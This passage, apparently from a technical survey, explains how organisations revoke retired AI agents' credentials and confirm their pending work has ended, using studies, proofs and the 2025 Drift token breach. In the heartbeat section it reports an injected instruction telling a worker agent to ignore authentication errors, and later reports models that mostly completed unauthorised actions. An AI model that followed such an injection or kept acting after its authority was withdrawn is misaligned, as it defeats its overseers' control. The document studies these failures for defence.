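At 10 requests a second, a one-hour token revoked just after issue still allows 3,600 × 10 = 36,000 requests before it expires. Revoking it halfway through its life allows 18,000. If the service also tolerates a minute of clock skew, the total rises by 600. If the service instead checks the token's revocation status and caches the result for 60 seconds, at most 600 requests get through after revocation.

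The rate should be the highest that the service permits, since someone who has stolen a key may use it faster than the agent usually does. If an agent has credentials at several services, the organisation has to wait until the longest window ends before it can certify that none of the credentials works.

A service can cut the time a revoked credential still works to almost zero by checking with the issuer on every request. This makes every request slower. If the issuer is unreachable, the service must either refuse requests, which stops legitimate work, or skip the check, which means it may accept revoked credentials.

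Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, argues that identity systems tolerate windows of about a minute because people make few requests in that time. He compares four ways of limiting a revoked agent, in a simulation where the agent makes 100 requests per tick, the simulation's unit of time:

| Method | Requests after revocation |
|---|---|
| Let the credential expire after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
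| Check its status periodically on use | 2,400 |
| Notify the agent's systems immediately, with a 5-tick network delay | 500 |
| Require renewal after every 50 requests | 50 |

These results did not vary between runs because they follow directly from the formulas, so they confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence of how real services behave. They do show that a limit on the number of requests holds however fast the agent works. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends such limits for the same reason.

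The limit applies to each permission separately, so an agent with 20 permissions, each good for 50 requests, could still make 1,000 requests after revocation. All services that accept the credential also have to share one counter, or the holder could use the full allowance at each. With a smaller allowance, the agent has to contact the issuer more often.

### Credentials that need a living parent

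Short-lived credentials expire even if the administrator overlooks them, as long as renewal stops. Deochake goes further and makes a helper agent's credential depend on continued signals from the parent agent that created the helper.

In the recommended configuration, the parent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds that contains the number of the current time period. When a helper logs in to a service, it sends the latest heartbeat along with its own signature. The service checks both signatures and rejects any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old, using only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. Once the parent stops, the helper has no fresh heartbeat to send, so nobody needs to find the helper or deliver a revocation notice to it.

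The longest possible window is the maximum heartbeat age plus the heartbeat interval plus the clock error, or 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds when clocks are one second apart. Deochake measured 39.2 seconds in a test without clock error, where the limit was 40 seconds.

He also tested the scheme with five worker agents running GPT-4o-mini, using settings that limited the window to 20 seconds. After he killed the agent that coordinated them, workers with ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds, when the measurement ended. At that rate, about four calls a second, they could have made some 14,000 calls in a full hour. Workers with heartbeat-bound credentials made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, an injected instruction told a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker kept trying, but the service refused all ten attempts.

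Deochake reports that his scheme cuts the window ninetyfold, from 3,600 seconds to 40, compared with hour-long tokens whose status nobody checks. Compared with a service that checks each token with the issuer, the scheme would have a much smaller advantage while the network works. Its main advantage would be in how it behaves when the network fails.

The guarantee fails if someone steals the parent's signing key, since the thief can then produce heartbeats indefinitely. Stopping the thief would require telling services over the network to reject that key, which is the dependency the scheme was meant to avoid. A slow clock also makes a service accept old heartbeats for longer, up to 70 seconds if the clock runs 30 seconds behind. Some deployments prepare heartbeats in advance to survive planned disconnections, and the helper can use those after the parent stops.

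For a planned retirement, the operator has to know which program signs the heartbeats. If a separate service signs them for the agent, the helpers' credentials stay valid after the agent's process ends. The scheme also has no effect at a bank or supplier that accepts ordinary keys without requiring a heartbeat.

### Authority passed between agents

Deochake's scheme treats agents as a tree in which each helper has one parent, so it does not fit helpers shared by several agents. *VERA* instead represents authority as a delegation graph. Each node is an agent or an original source of authority, called a root, and each arrow shows one party granting authority to another. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root.

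*VERA*'s rule, which stops only the agents left with no such path, is then a short calculation. For a graph *G* and a withdrawn edge *e*, the set to revoke is

*T* = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

where reach(*G*) means every node in *G* that has a path from a root, and the backslash means "except those in". A computer can find this set by tracing the graph twice, once with the edge and once without it.

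Consider a graph of four nodes: a company, its invoicing agent, a scanning helper and a currency helper. The company authorised the invoicing agent, which authorised both helpers. The company also authorised the currency helper directly, because the sales department uses it. The graph therefore has four edges:

- company → invoicing agent
- invoicing agent → scanning helper
- invoicing agent → currency helper
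- company → currency helper

Suppose the company withdraws its grant to the invoicing agent. All four nodes were reachable before. Afterwards only the company and the currency helper are, so the rule revokes the invoicing agent and the scanning helper. Simpler methods give different answers:

| Method | Invoicing agent | Scanning helper | Currency helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA*'s rule | Revoked | Revoked | Keeps its authority |
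| Revoke the agent and everything below it | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked by mistake |
| Revoke only the agent | Revoked | Missed | Keeps its authority |
| Revoke everything below it on the company's own systems, if a vendor hosts the scanning helper | Revoked | Missed | Revoked by mistake |

Withdrawing several grants at once can cause another error. Suppose the sales department also stops using the currency helper, and the company withdraws that direct grant on the same day. If its software checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, each calculation assumes the other path survives, so the helper keeps its authority even though both paths are gone. The software has to remove both edges before tracing the graph. In randomly generated graphs, *VERA* found that combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of sampled batches.

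*VERA* also replayed 1,960 single withdrawals from test workflows built with LangGraph. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant gave the correct set in 35.7% of cases, and stopping at the organisation's boundary did so in 49.0%. The researchers designed these workflows, so the percentages do not show how often real organisations would make either mistake. Shared steps seem common in practice, since 31 of the 47 workflow graphs that the researchers extracted from public applications had a step with more than one parent. However, these graphs show how work flows, not necessarily who authorised whom.

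*VERA*'s rule assumes that one surviving grant is enough for a helper to keep its access. If a helper needs approval from two departments, withdrawing either approval should stop it, but the rule would leave its access in place. The calculation also misses any grant that is absent from the recorded graph. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let a holder make a more restricted copy for a helper without contacting the issuer, so there may be no central list of copies. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation down such delegation chains as largely unsolved.

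A helper can stop working even when one of its grants survives. The currency helper may hold only the key that the invoicing agent obtained for it, and deleting that key would stop it despite the company's direct grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes a transfer step. The system reruns the authorisation check using only the independent grant and, if the check passes, records that grant as the basis for the helper's work. A signed receipt ties the transfer to one helper and one exact operation, so nobody can use it to widen the helper's powers. With ordinary API keys, an administrator can do much the same by giving the helper a new key under the company's own grant before deleting the old one.

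### Keys the agent shared, copied or created

Revoking a key that several programs share stops all of them, so administrators often hesitate to do it, which leaves the retired agent with access. The remedy is to give every other program its own key, wait until each has switched, and then delete the shared one. The service's log may not show which programs use the shared key, because it records only a generic key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the same problem with agents that an organisation never registered, which often run on shared keys or on keys stored in someone's local files.

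An agent may have written its key into a script, a configuration file or its own memory. Deleting the key at the service that issued it stops every copy from working there, whereas deleting copies leaves the key valid for anyone who has another. The administrator therefore needs to know which keys exist and who issued them. Searching for copies can also reveal keys that the inventory missed.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes preventing copies of an agent's key by holding it in hardware that signs requests but never releases the key. The design also limits each key to one service and requires a person to sign the agent's mandate. An organisation could then end an agent's access by disabling the device, provided that the services accept no other credential. Disabling the device would not end sessions that services had already opened.

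Revoking an agent's own key may not disable the keys it created, and those are the hardest to find by starting from the agent. The best source is the issuing service, if it records who created each key. If it records only the date, an administrator can ask all key owners to claim their keys, then suspend any that remain unclaimed. A key that an agent created in an employee's session may be listed under the employee's name, so the search has to include keys that seem to belong to people.

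### Why a receipt is not proof

A revocation notice may pass through several systems before it reaches the one that accepts or refuses the agent's requests. In large deployments that system is often a gateway, a program between agents and their tools that decides which calls to let through. Liu and colleagues divide the notice's progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sending system queues a notice.
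3. The receiving system acknowledges it.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it and returns its own receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect through any gateway during a stated observation period.

Many systems would report success at the third or fourth stage. To test whether that report is reliable, the researchers connected a login server to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They used a firewall rule to block the second receiver from reaching its gateways, then revoked the agent's session. The second receiver acknowledged and stored the notice as usual, but its four gateways never got it. They allowed all 112 calls they received, and every one changed a file or a database row. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs.

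The result was identical in all 30 rounds on each of two separately built networks. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The failure rate of 49.78% reflects how the researchers divided the calls between receivers and is not an estimate of how often such faults occur. The experiment shows that gateways can still be open after a notice has been stored. The researchers also prove that a successful revocation and a failed one can leave identical evidence up to the fourth stage, so no rule based only on that evidence can tell them apart.

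A repeat of the test used an agent that chose each step after seeing the last result. When every gateway had applied the revocation, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When one path was cut, the agent kept going because it met no refusal, and it made 344 more calls that produced 145 changes.

A second delivery channel might not have fixed the fault, because once the receiver had acknowledged the notice, the sender treated it as delivered and no longer held it for collection. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping a notice pending until the gateways themselves have confirmed it.

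Their monitoring program checks all six stages and reports completion, partial enforcement, missing evidence or a violation. In an audit of eight prepared cases, only one of them a complete revocation, it classified all eight correctly. A rule that accepted the receiver's stored notice as completion was wrong in seven, and one that accepted receipts from all the gateways was wrong in five. The researchers built the cases to expose such errors, so the counts show what kinds of mistakes occur but not how often. Even a verdict of completion covers only the listed gateways and calls during the chosen period, so a gateway missing from the list could still be open.

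### The Drift revocation of August 2025

Drift is a chat agent that companies add to their websites and connect to their customer records. Its owner, Salesloft, had to revoke its customers' tokens in bulk after thieves stole them. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft, not its customers, held the tokens, so breaking into Salesloft's side also gave access to the customers' systems. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the company said that the intruders entered its GitHub account between March and June and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

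*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

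This revocation apparently did not cover every service. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled the connection, and then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. So for eight days after the mass revocation, a company that checked only its Salesforce connection could have believed the incident was over.

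The stolen records also contained passwords and keys that customers had pasted into them. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves searched the data for such secrets, including keys to Amazon's cloud services. Revoking Drift's tokens could not disable these. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all.

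The leaked Salesforce tokens worked for about 12 days after the first recorded misuse, and the thieves may have held them for longer. The keys in the stolen records could have stayed valid until their owners looked for them. One incident cannot establish a typical figure, but 12 days is far longer than the lifetime of an ordinary access token, so a short access-token lifetime gives little protection if the holder can renew it. Salesloft later said it had shortened sessions on its internal systems and reduced privileges to the minimum.

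An organisation retiring an outside vendor's agent is in the same position, except that nothing has been stolen. Cancelling the contract does not revoke the tokens stored on the vendor's servers. The organisation has to revoke them at each connected service, which it can do without the vendor's help if the service lists its authorised applications.

### What testing an old credential proves

After revoking a key, an administrator can try to use it. If the service refuses, the test shows only that the key failed for that request, at that endpoint (the network address that received it), at that time. The test does not check the agent's other keys or any sessions that the agent opened earlier with the revoked key.

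A refused request does not always mean that the key has been revoked. Web services normally return code 401 when they do not accept a credential, and 403 when they recognise the caller but forbid the action, so a 403 may mean that the key still works for something else. A timeout does not show whether the key still works, and a service that accepts requests only from certain addresses might refuse the administrator while still accepting the helper. The administrator can rule out most of these explanations by sending a harmless read request from the helper's machine before the revocation, confirming that it succeeds, and repeating the same request afterwards.

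A single test can also miss a gateway that has not applied the revocation. If a service spreads requests at random over eight gateways and one is stale, a test has a seven in eight chance of missing it, and it takes 23 tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. Testing each gateway directly is better where the service allows it. The administrator should also wait until the exposure window has passed, because a service that accepts the revoked credential before then might be relying on a cache that is about to expire.

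### The example agent's helper key

Deleting the example agent's account at the manufacturer's central login service may leave the helper's key valid, because the accounting system issued the key and checks it against its own list. The helper would then keep entering scanned invoices under the authority of an agent that no longer exists.

An administrator first checks the accounting system's list of keys for any that the agent created. The company then decides whether to keep the helper. If the replacement agent will use it, the company registers the helper under a named employee, gives it a new key with permission only to enter invoices, and confirms that the helper is using the new key. If nobody needs the helper, the administrator stops its process. In both cases the administrator deletes the old key, since a copy may survive in the helper's configuration or in a script.

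Suppose the accounting system caches each key's status for 60 seconds and allows 10 requests a second. Up to 600 more requests could get through after the deletion, so the administrator waits more than a minute before testing. The accounting system has two endpoints, one for single entries and one for bulk uploads, and the administrator checks that both reject the old key. The administrator also checks whether the helper used its key to create others, then deletes and tests those keys and any created with them.

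If the list of keys records who made each one, and every key that traces back to the agent fails at both endpoints, the company can certify that none of those keys worked in the accounting system at the time of the test. If the list omits creators and three keys remain unclaimed, the verdict is undetermined until the company suspends them. The certificate would not cover invoices that the helper submitted before the deletion and the accounting system has accepted but not yet processed.

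## Closing actions that were authorised before revocation

Many services check a credential only when a request arrives, then finish the work later without checking again. The accounting system may handle the helper's last invoices this way. An action can therefore take effect after the credentials that authorised it have all been revoked.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, divides the route from permission to effect into five parts:

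1. A grant is a standing permission, such as a company's rule that its agent may order payments.
2. An authorisation is a single approval under that grant, such as a bank's acceptance of one payment order.
3. A carrier, such as a queue entry, a retry or a half-processed request, takes the authorisation forward.
4. The effect frontier is the last point at which anyone can prevent the effect.
5. The effect follows, for example when the money leaves the account.

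Revocation usually withdraws a permission, but that alone does not stop an operation that has already passed the permission check, because the operation is not checked again. For example, a tool call can finish after its framework has reported the run cancelled. The point after which an effect can no longer be prevented can also come earlier than it appears to, because a service may pass it before reporting that the work is complete. A refund or correction after that point is a separate effect and does not prevent the original one.

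### Future use, effects and quiescence

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three conditions that people might all describe as "access has ended". Future-use closure means no later attempt under the grant can obtain a new authorisation. Effect closure means no authorisation already issued can still lead to an effect that policy rejects. Quiescence means no authorisation already issued can still lead to any effect, acceptable or not.

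Suppose a company's policy allows payments only for genuine invoices. Its agent has a key at the bank and may have left one payment in the queue.

| Situation at the bank | Future-use closure | Effect closure | Quiescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key deleted, payment for a false invoice queued | Yes | No | No |
| Key deleted, payment for a genuine invoice queued | Yes | Yes | No |
| Key still valid, nothing queued | No | Yes | Yes |
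| Key deleted, nothing queued | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deleting the key achieves only future-use closure. Quiescence guarantees effect closure but isn't required for it, since harmless work may continue. An organisation retiring an agent needs both kinds of closure, a combination Santos-Grueiro calls lineage closure.

Whether a leftover payment breaks effect closure depends on the company's policy. If the company rejects every payment made under a retired agent's authority, even the genuine invoice breaks effect closure, and the company has to cancel it. The company therefore has to decide which leftover work it will accept before anyone can certify that the rest is gone.

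### Four systems in which work outlived its check

Santos-Grueiro tested six routes from authorisation to effect in four widely used systems. In each test, he held up work that the system had already authorised, changed the permission or the data it relied on, and waited for the system's usual sign of success. He then released the work to see whether it still took effect.

Kafka is a system that programs use to pass records to one another. It stores the records on servers called brokers, each of which checks writers against its own copy of an access list. Kafka can report that it has deleted a permission while one broker still has the old list, and in all 10 trials such a broker accepted a forbidden write. Waiting for every broker to apply the deletion is not enough, because a request may already have passed its permission check. Santos-Grueiro paused a request between the check and the write,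 and when he released it after every broker had applied the deletion, it still wrote its record. His first model had treated the wait as sufficient. It described the access lists correctly but did not extend to the effect frontier, which was the write itself.

Liu and colleagues found a failure in which some gateways never received a revocation. In Kafka, the failure occurred even though every broker had received and applied the revocation.

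NATS, another messaging system, lets an administrator purge stored messages. After a purge, its counters showed no messages in storage, none waiting for delivery and none awaiting acknowledgement. The counters were accurate, but they covered only what NATS held. NATS had already delivered one message to an application, which was still working on it and went on to publish a new record in all 30 trials.

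In Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, Santos-Grueiro paused a request to create a settings object after Kubernetes had approved it, then deleted the only permission that allowed the request. Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind but still stored the object from the paused one in all 30 trials.

In the GitHub case, the code changes after approval, but nothing is revoked. A reviewer approves a commit, which is a specific version of the code, and an agent asks GitHub to merge the branch that contains it. Someone can add another commit to the branch before the merge. GitHub's API lets the caller specify the reviewed commit and rejects the merge if the branch's latest commit is a different one. Santos-Grueiro tested a tool in GitHub's official server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, and found that it lacked this option.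 In a full run, the tool merged a commit other than the approved one.

An agent with only this tool cannot solve the problem by checking the branch more often, because the branch can change after the last check. If the agent merges, it may merge the wrong commit, and if it keeps waiting, it never finishes its assigned work, so no strategy available through the tool guarantees both safety and completion.

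Safeguards seem to get lost when developers turn an interface into a tool for agents. Santos-Grueiro checked one safeguard in each of 20 operations. Ordinary software libraries preserved all 20, but the agent tools preserved 11, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different decision point.

He repaired the six routes in three ways. Binding fixes the action's exact target or identity in advance. Rechecking tests the permission or the data again after the last relevant change. Fencing restricts work that has already passed its check, or waits for it to finish.

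| Route | Forbidden effects before repair | Repair | Forbidden effects after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merge after the branch moved | 25 of 25 | Bind the merge to the reviewed commit | 0 of 25 |
| NATS message delivered twice | 10 of 10 | Bind each output to one identifier | 0 of 10 |
| Kubernetes object altered after its check | 25 of 25 | Recheck the final object | 0 of 25 |
| Kubernetes request approved before revocation | 30 of 30 | Recheck the permission | 0 of 30 |
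| NATS message handed over before a purge | 30 of 30 | Wait for the application to finish | 0 of 30 |
| Kafka write authorised before revocation | 10 of 10 | Fence the write | 0 of 10 |

The repairs also let all the legitimate test work finish. Santos-Grueiro designed the trials to trigger each gap, so the counts show that the gaps exist but not how often they cause problems in practice.

Some of the repairs have limits. NATS remembers identifiers only for a set period. When that period was set to 0.5 seconds, a retry that arrived after 0.8 seconds produced the output a second time. Kubernetes repeats the permission check slightly before it stores the object, so a revocation between the check and the storage could still come too late.

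All four systems behaved as their documentation allows. The NATS maintainers told Santos-Grueiro that the behaviour he reported was intended, and discussions with GitHub and Kafka were still open when he submitted the paper. An organisation should therefore not expect software updates to remove these gaps before it retires an agent.

### How the Kafka fence works

Santos-Grueiro's repair for Kafka, called Effect Fence, keeps track of each write from its permission check until the record is in the log:

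1. When a broker authorises a write, the fence notes the current version of the permission, called an epoch, and opens a lease for that request.
2. The request holds its lease until the broker has written the record.
3. When an administrator revokes the permission, the fence closes the epoch and refuses new leases under it.
4. The fence waits for the existing leases to end, and for every broker to show that it has applied the deletion since its last restart.
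5. It then reports that the revocation is complete.

Writes that are already in progress may finish while the fence is waiting, but none can finish after it reports success.

Santos-Grueiro tested the fence on Kafka 4.3.1 with one controller and three brokers, removing parts of it to see which were necessary. The gap stayed open in all eight runs when the fence only refused new requests, and also when it only waited for old ones. In 120 trials with a stalled write, the fence withheld its report until the write had finished. It also let unrelated work continue, unlike a cruder version that held up everything on the broker.

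The full fence reduced the number of records Kafka handled per second by about 19% with 32 simultaneous writers and 15% with 128. These figures are approximate because the load on the host machine was not controlled. Once the brokers' evidence was up to date, the fence typically reported success about 19 milliseconds after the deletion.

The guarantee covers ordinary writes by one user to one topic (a named stream of records in Kafka) on a fixed set of brokers. It does not cover transactions, other credentials that could write to the same topic, or brokers that join later. The prototype would also need a maintained connection to Kafka's write process before anyone could rely on it in production.

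His broader tool, EffectBound, takes a description of a service's interface and determines whether any strategy could truthfully report closure while letting required work finish. A proof checker verifies the answer, but a person has to write the description, and the tool cannot detect a route the person left out. Such an omission caused the error in the first Kafka model. In an audit of eight operations, seven lacked enough evidence for EffectBound to analyse them, which suggests missing documentation may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics.

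### Checking authority when the effect happens

A service can prevent many late actions by checking authority in the same step that makes the effect permanent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorisation. The service goes ahead only if it has a complete justification with these parts:

- a live grant that covers this exact effect;
- current premises, meaning the facts that the approval relied on, such as the version of a file;
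- completed dependencies, such as another task that had to finish first;
- a binding between the request and the approved target, operation and content;
- an eligible path, meaning that nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced the request.

All parts of the justification for an action have to come from the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but later withdraws the approval. The first approval is still live but applies to an old version, and the second has been withdrawn. A service that checked each part separately could combine the live grant from the first approval with the current version number from the second, and make a change that no live approval covers.

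Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, collects signed statements from the systems responsible for each fact and selects one complete justification. The service then checks that justification as part of the write. If a separate system manages approvals, it issues an expiring, single-use reservation for the exact effect.

In tests with the LangChain framework, where authority changed after an action was approved but before it ran, CommitGate blocked 28 writes that LangChain's normal path carried out. It added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

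He also tested whether agents would notice such changes on their own. The prompt told five models the authorisation rule, but when they were not notified of the change, they mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these effects for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and fewer for Qwen and Gemma. Organisations therefore have good reason to put the check in the service rather than rely on the agent.

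If a bank checked for a live grant when it released a payment, withdrawing the agent's grant on Monday would stop a payment due on Wednesday. The company would have to arrange this check with the bank before retiring the agent. An unused reservation would also count as a carrier until it expired. Commit-time authorisation does not cover actions that bypass the protected service or information that the agent has already disclosed.

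### Closing work across several providers

A retired agent may have left work with several providers, and their separate reports may not reliably show whether any of it is unfinished. For example, an accounting system could report no unfinished work because it has just sent a payment order to the bank, while the bank reports none because the order has not arrived. Both reports would be true even though the order was still in transit.

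In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that covers both the providers and the messages between them. They call its goal root-scoped quiescence. The procedure closes the work that depends on one root, such as the company's grant to its invoicing agent, and lets everything else continue:

1. Retire the authority. A central ledger stops issuing or extending anything under the old grant. In the same step, it fixes the list of providers to check and the list of messages already sent under the grant.
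2. Fence each provider. Each one records a barrier in its own log and refuses any later action under the old grant. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the barrier.
3. Account for messages in transit. Each message needs exactly one final outcome: a listed provider accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
4. Preserve independent work. If another live grant fully supports a task, the system transfers the task to that grant, using the signed receipt described in the previous section.
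5. Combine the providers' signed reports and return a verdict.

A provider may accept an old request after the authority is retired but before the provider is fenced. The procedure allows this but requires a receipt. Each provider's log determines whether the request came before or after its barrier, so the providers' clocks do not have to be synchronised.

The rule for messages in transit is

*S* = *T* = *R*,

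where *T* is the list of messages fixed when the authority was retired, *S* is the list that providers report having sent, and *R* is the list with final outcomes. The comparison uses identifiers, not totals. Suppose *T* contains messages A and B, but the outcomes list B twice and omits A. Both lists have two entries, yet A is still missing.

The procedure can return three verdicts:

- Not quiescent: the evidence shows that something is still live, such as an open task, a message without an outcome, or an action accepted after a barrier.
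- Indeterminate: the evidence does not show anything live, but some of it is missing, out of date or contradictory.
- Quiescent: every provider has a working barrier, and the procedure has accounted for every task and message.

A known live item makes the verdict "not quiescent" even if other evidence is missing. Waiting longer never turns "indeterminate" into "quiescent" by itself.

A verdict of quiescence means only that the retired authority cannot lead any listed provider to accept a new action. Other agents may still be running, and actions accepted before a barrier may still be settling. If a bank has given final acceptance to a payment and issued the receipt, the verdict can be "quiescent" on Monday even though the money will move on Wednesday. An organisation that objects to the payment itself also needs effect closure.

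Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never returns a false "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold, including that the list of providers is complete, that there is a fence in front of every relevant action, and that reports are truthful. A complete list may be the hardest to guarantee in practice, since agents can start work that nobody recorded.

They also tested an implementation, and all 17 cases gave the expected outcome. In the most informative cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller tried to stop it:

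| What the controller did | Late action |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | Accepted in 2 of 2 cases |
| Retired the authority but installed no fence | Accepted in 1 of 1 |
| Retired the authority and installed a fence | Rejected in 2 of 2 |

The fence also rejected the late action after a restart and, in another case, when a second program had started with out-of-date records. A separately written checker confirmed all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 traces that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to make the records look intact.

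These results come from the authors' own small test suite, which ran on local files and contacted no outside provider. They show that the implementation follows its rules in the chosen cases, but not that a real bank or cloud service would supply the receipts the procedure needs.

### Why an opaque endpoint cannot be certified from outside

An opaque endpoint is an outside service that offers no reliable way to list, block or confirm the end of an agent's pending work. Zhu and Wang prove that no outside verifier can be both sound and complete in certifying that such an endpoint is quiescent, meaning that no work remains. A sound verifier would never certify quiescence while work remains, and a complete one would always certify it when none does.

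The argument compares two possible worlds. In one, the endpoint has no work left from the retired agent. In the other, it has one delayed callback, an action it will perform when some event occurs. The callback still holds the retired authority and can produce an effect. The endpoint provides no list that would reveal the callback and no fence that would stop it, so the verifier cannot tell the two worlds apart.

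The verifier's answer can depend only on what it observes, so it must give the same answer in both worlds or, if it uses chance, give each answer with the same probability in both. If it ever answers "quiescent", it can do so while the callback remains, so it is unsound. If it never does, it fails to certify the world where nothing remains, so it is incomplete. No verifier can avoid both failures, and the sound answer is "indeterminate".

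The GitHub case has the same structure. An agent sees the same commit whether or not the branch is about to change, but it should merge in only one of those situations.

The endpoint has to provide something new: a complete list, a fence, an enforced expiry or a final receipt. A cleverer verifier would not help, because it would have the same evidence. Nor would waiting, unless the endpoint enforced a deadline, since the callback could be set for a later date. Sometimes the organisation can install a fence itself. For example, its gateway can block a callback that has to pass through it. This would not stop an effect inside the endpoint, such as a bank moving money between accounts.

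The proof rules out a guarantee, but not an informed estimate. If thousands of earlier requests to a service all finished within an hour, a company could reasonably expect that a day-old request has finished too. This assumes the service still behaves as it did, and any certificate should state that assumption.

### Bounded Agent Closure

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026), a technical note from the RISU Institute, is specifically about decommissioning agents. As Zhu and Wang describe it, Lee's framework, Bounded Agent Closure, groups the evidence by authority, execution, commitment and operational state. A verifier then compares the evidence with a specification of what must be closed.

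Lee's framework checks evidence but does not carry out the shutdown. Zhu and Wang's procedure retires the authority, installs the fences and collects the reports, so an organisation could use it to produce the evidence that Lee's framework assesses. The combination would still depend on what providers disclose, because a verifier that receives nothing useful from an opaque endpoint still cannot tell the two worlds apart.

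### Requests with unknown outcomes

Even when a provider normally reports outcomes clearly, a failed connection can leave the outcome of a request unknown. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking the grant then blocks a retry but does not show whether the original request succeeded. The organisation has to ask the provider about the request or obtain a record of its outcome.

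Until the outcome of a request is known, the organisation should keep a record of the request, its authorisation and the fact that its outcome is unknown. It should also treat any money or quantity involved as possibly used. For example, if a company has a budget of €10,000 and a €4,000 payment is unresolved, the replacement agent can safely spend only €6,000.

An identifier that lets the bank recognise a duplicate can prevent a second payment without revealing whether the first one went through. It also works less well with agents than with ordinary programs, because after a timeout an agent may change its plan, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the new attempt may lack the original identifier. An investigator who searches only for that identifier could miss a second payment for the same invoice. It is safer to search by supplier, invoice number and amount as well.

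### The example agent's queued payment

On Monday, the manufacturer revokes the invoicing agent's access to the bank, but a payment the agent has already ordered is still due for release on Wednesday. The grant was the manufacturer's permission for the agent to order payments, and the authorisation was the bank's acceptance of this order. The carrier is the payment's entry in the bank's queue. The frontier is the moment on Wednesday after which the bank will no longer cancel the payment.

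Revoking the key stops the agent from placing new orders with the bank, provided that it has no other way to place them. The company should also notify the bank directly. *Law at the Speed of AI* explains that, under common law, a company can remain bound to a third party that deals with its agent in good faith before learning of the revocation. A record of when the notice arrived would help settle any dispute about orders placed around that time.

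Suppose an employee checks the invoice and finds it genuine. The company's policy accepts the payment, so the employee lets it stand, but still has to check that the order fixes the account number and the amount. If the bank looks up the supplier's account number only when it releases the payment, someone could change it before Wednesday, the same weakness as in the GitHub tool. If the order fixes both details, the company has effect closure for this payment on Monday, although the payment is still pending.

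Now suppose the invoice is a duplicate. The employee cancels the payment through the company's own bank account. The claim to check is that this payment can no longer leave the account, and the verdict depends on the bank's response.

| Evidence from the bank | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It acknowledges the cancellation request, but the payment is still in the queue | No |
| The connection fails before it replies | Undetermined |
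| It lists the payment as cancelled, and its terms make that status final | Yes |
| It offers no way to check the payment's status | Undetermined |

If the connection fails, the employee looks up the payment's status by its reference number. Sending the cancellation again may be harmless, but a second acknowledgement would not show what happened to the payment.

The company asks the bank for a list of every order placed under the agent's access, including standing orders and failed payments that the bank may retry. If the list is complete and every order on it has a final status, the company can certify that no payment ordered by the agent remains pending at that bank.

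If the bank provides neither a list nor a final status, the company has to wait for its account statement. A debit on Wednesday would show that the duplicate payment went through. If no debit appears, the verdict remains undetermined, because the bank may only have delayed the payment. The verdict becomes "yes" when the bank confirms the cancellation, or when a deadline passes after which the bank's terms guarantee it will not release the order.

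## Comparing snapshots of the environment

Closing an agent's pending work prevents further changes but doesn't identify those already made. To find them, an organisation can record the state of its systems (a snapshot) before the agent starts and again at retirement, then compare the two snapshots. The list of differences is called a diff.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the items to observe, such as every file in certain folders and every row in certain tables.
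2. Record the value of each item before the agent starts. This first snapshot is the baseline.
3. Record the values again at retirement, once the agent has stopped and its pending work has finished.
4. List every item whose value differs.

Let *I* be the set of observed items, and let *S*₀(*i*) and *S*₁(*i*) be the values of item *i* in the first and second snapshots. The diff is

*D* = { *i* ∈ *I* : *S*₀(*i*) ≠ *S*₁(*i*) }.

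An item that does not exist has the value "absent". The agent or someone else added the item if only *S*₀(*i*) is absent, deleted it if only *S*₁(*i*) is absent, and modified it if neither value is absent and the two differ. *I* has to be a rule, such as "every file in the accounts folder", because a fixed list of names would miss any file created later.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method to test agents on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It treats each service as a set of database tables and matches rows by their unique identifiers. Every difference must fit a change the task required or involve only fields the testers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Any other difference counts as a side effect, and the agent fails the task.

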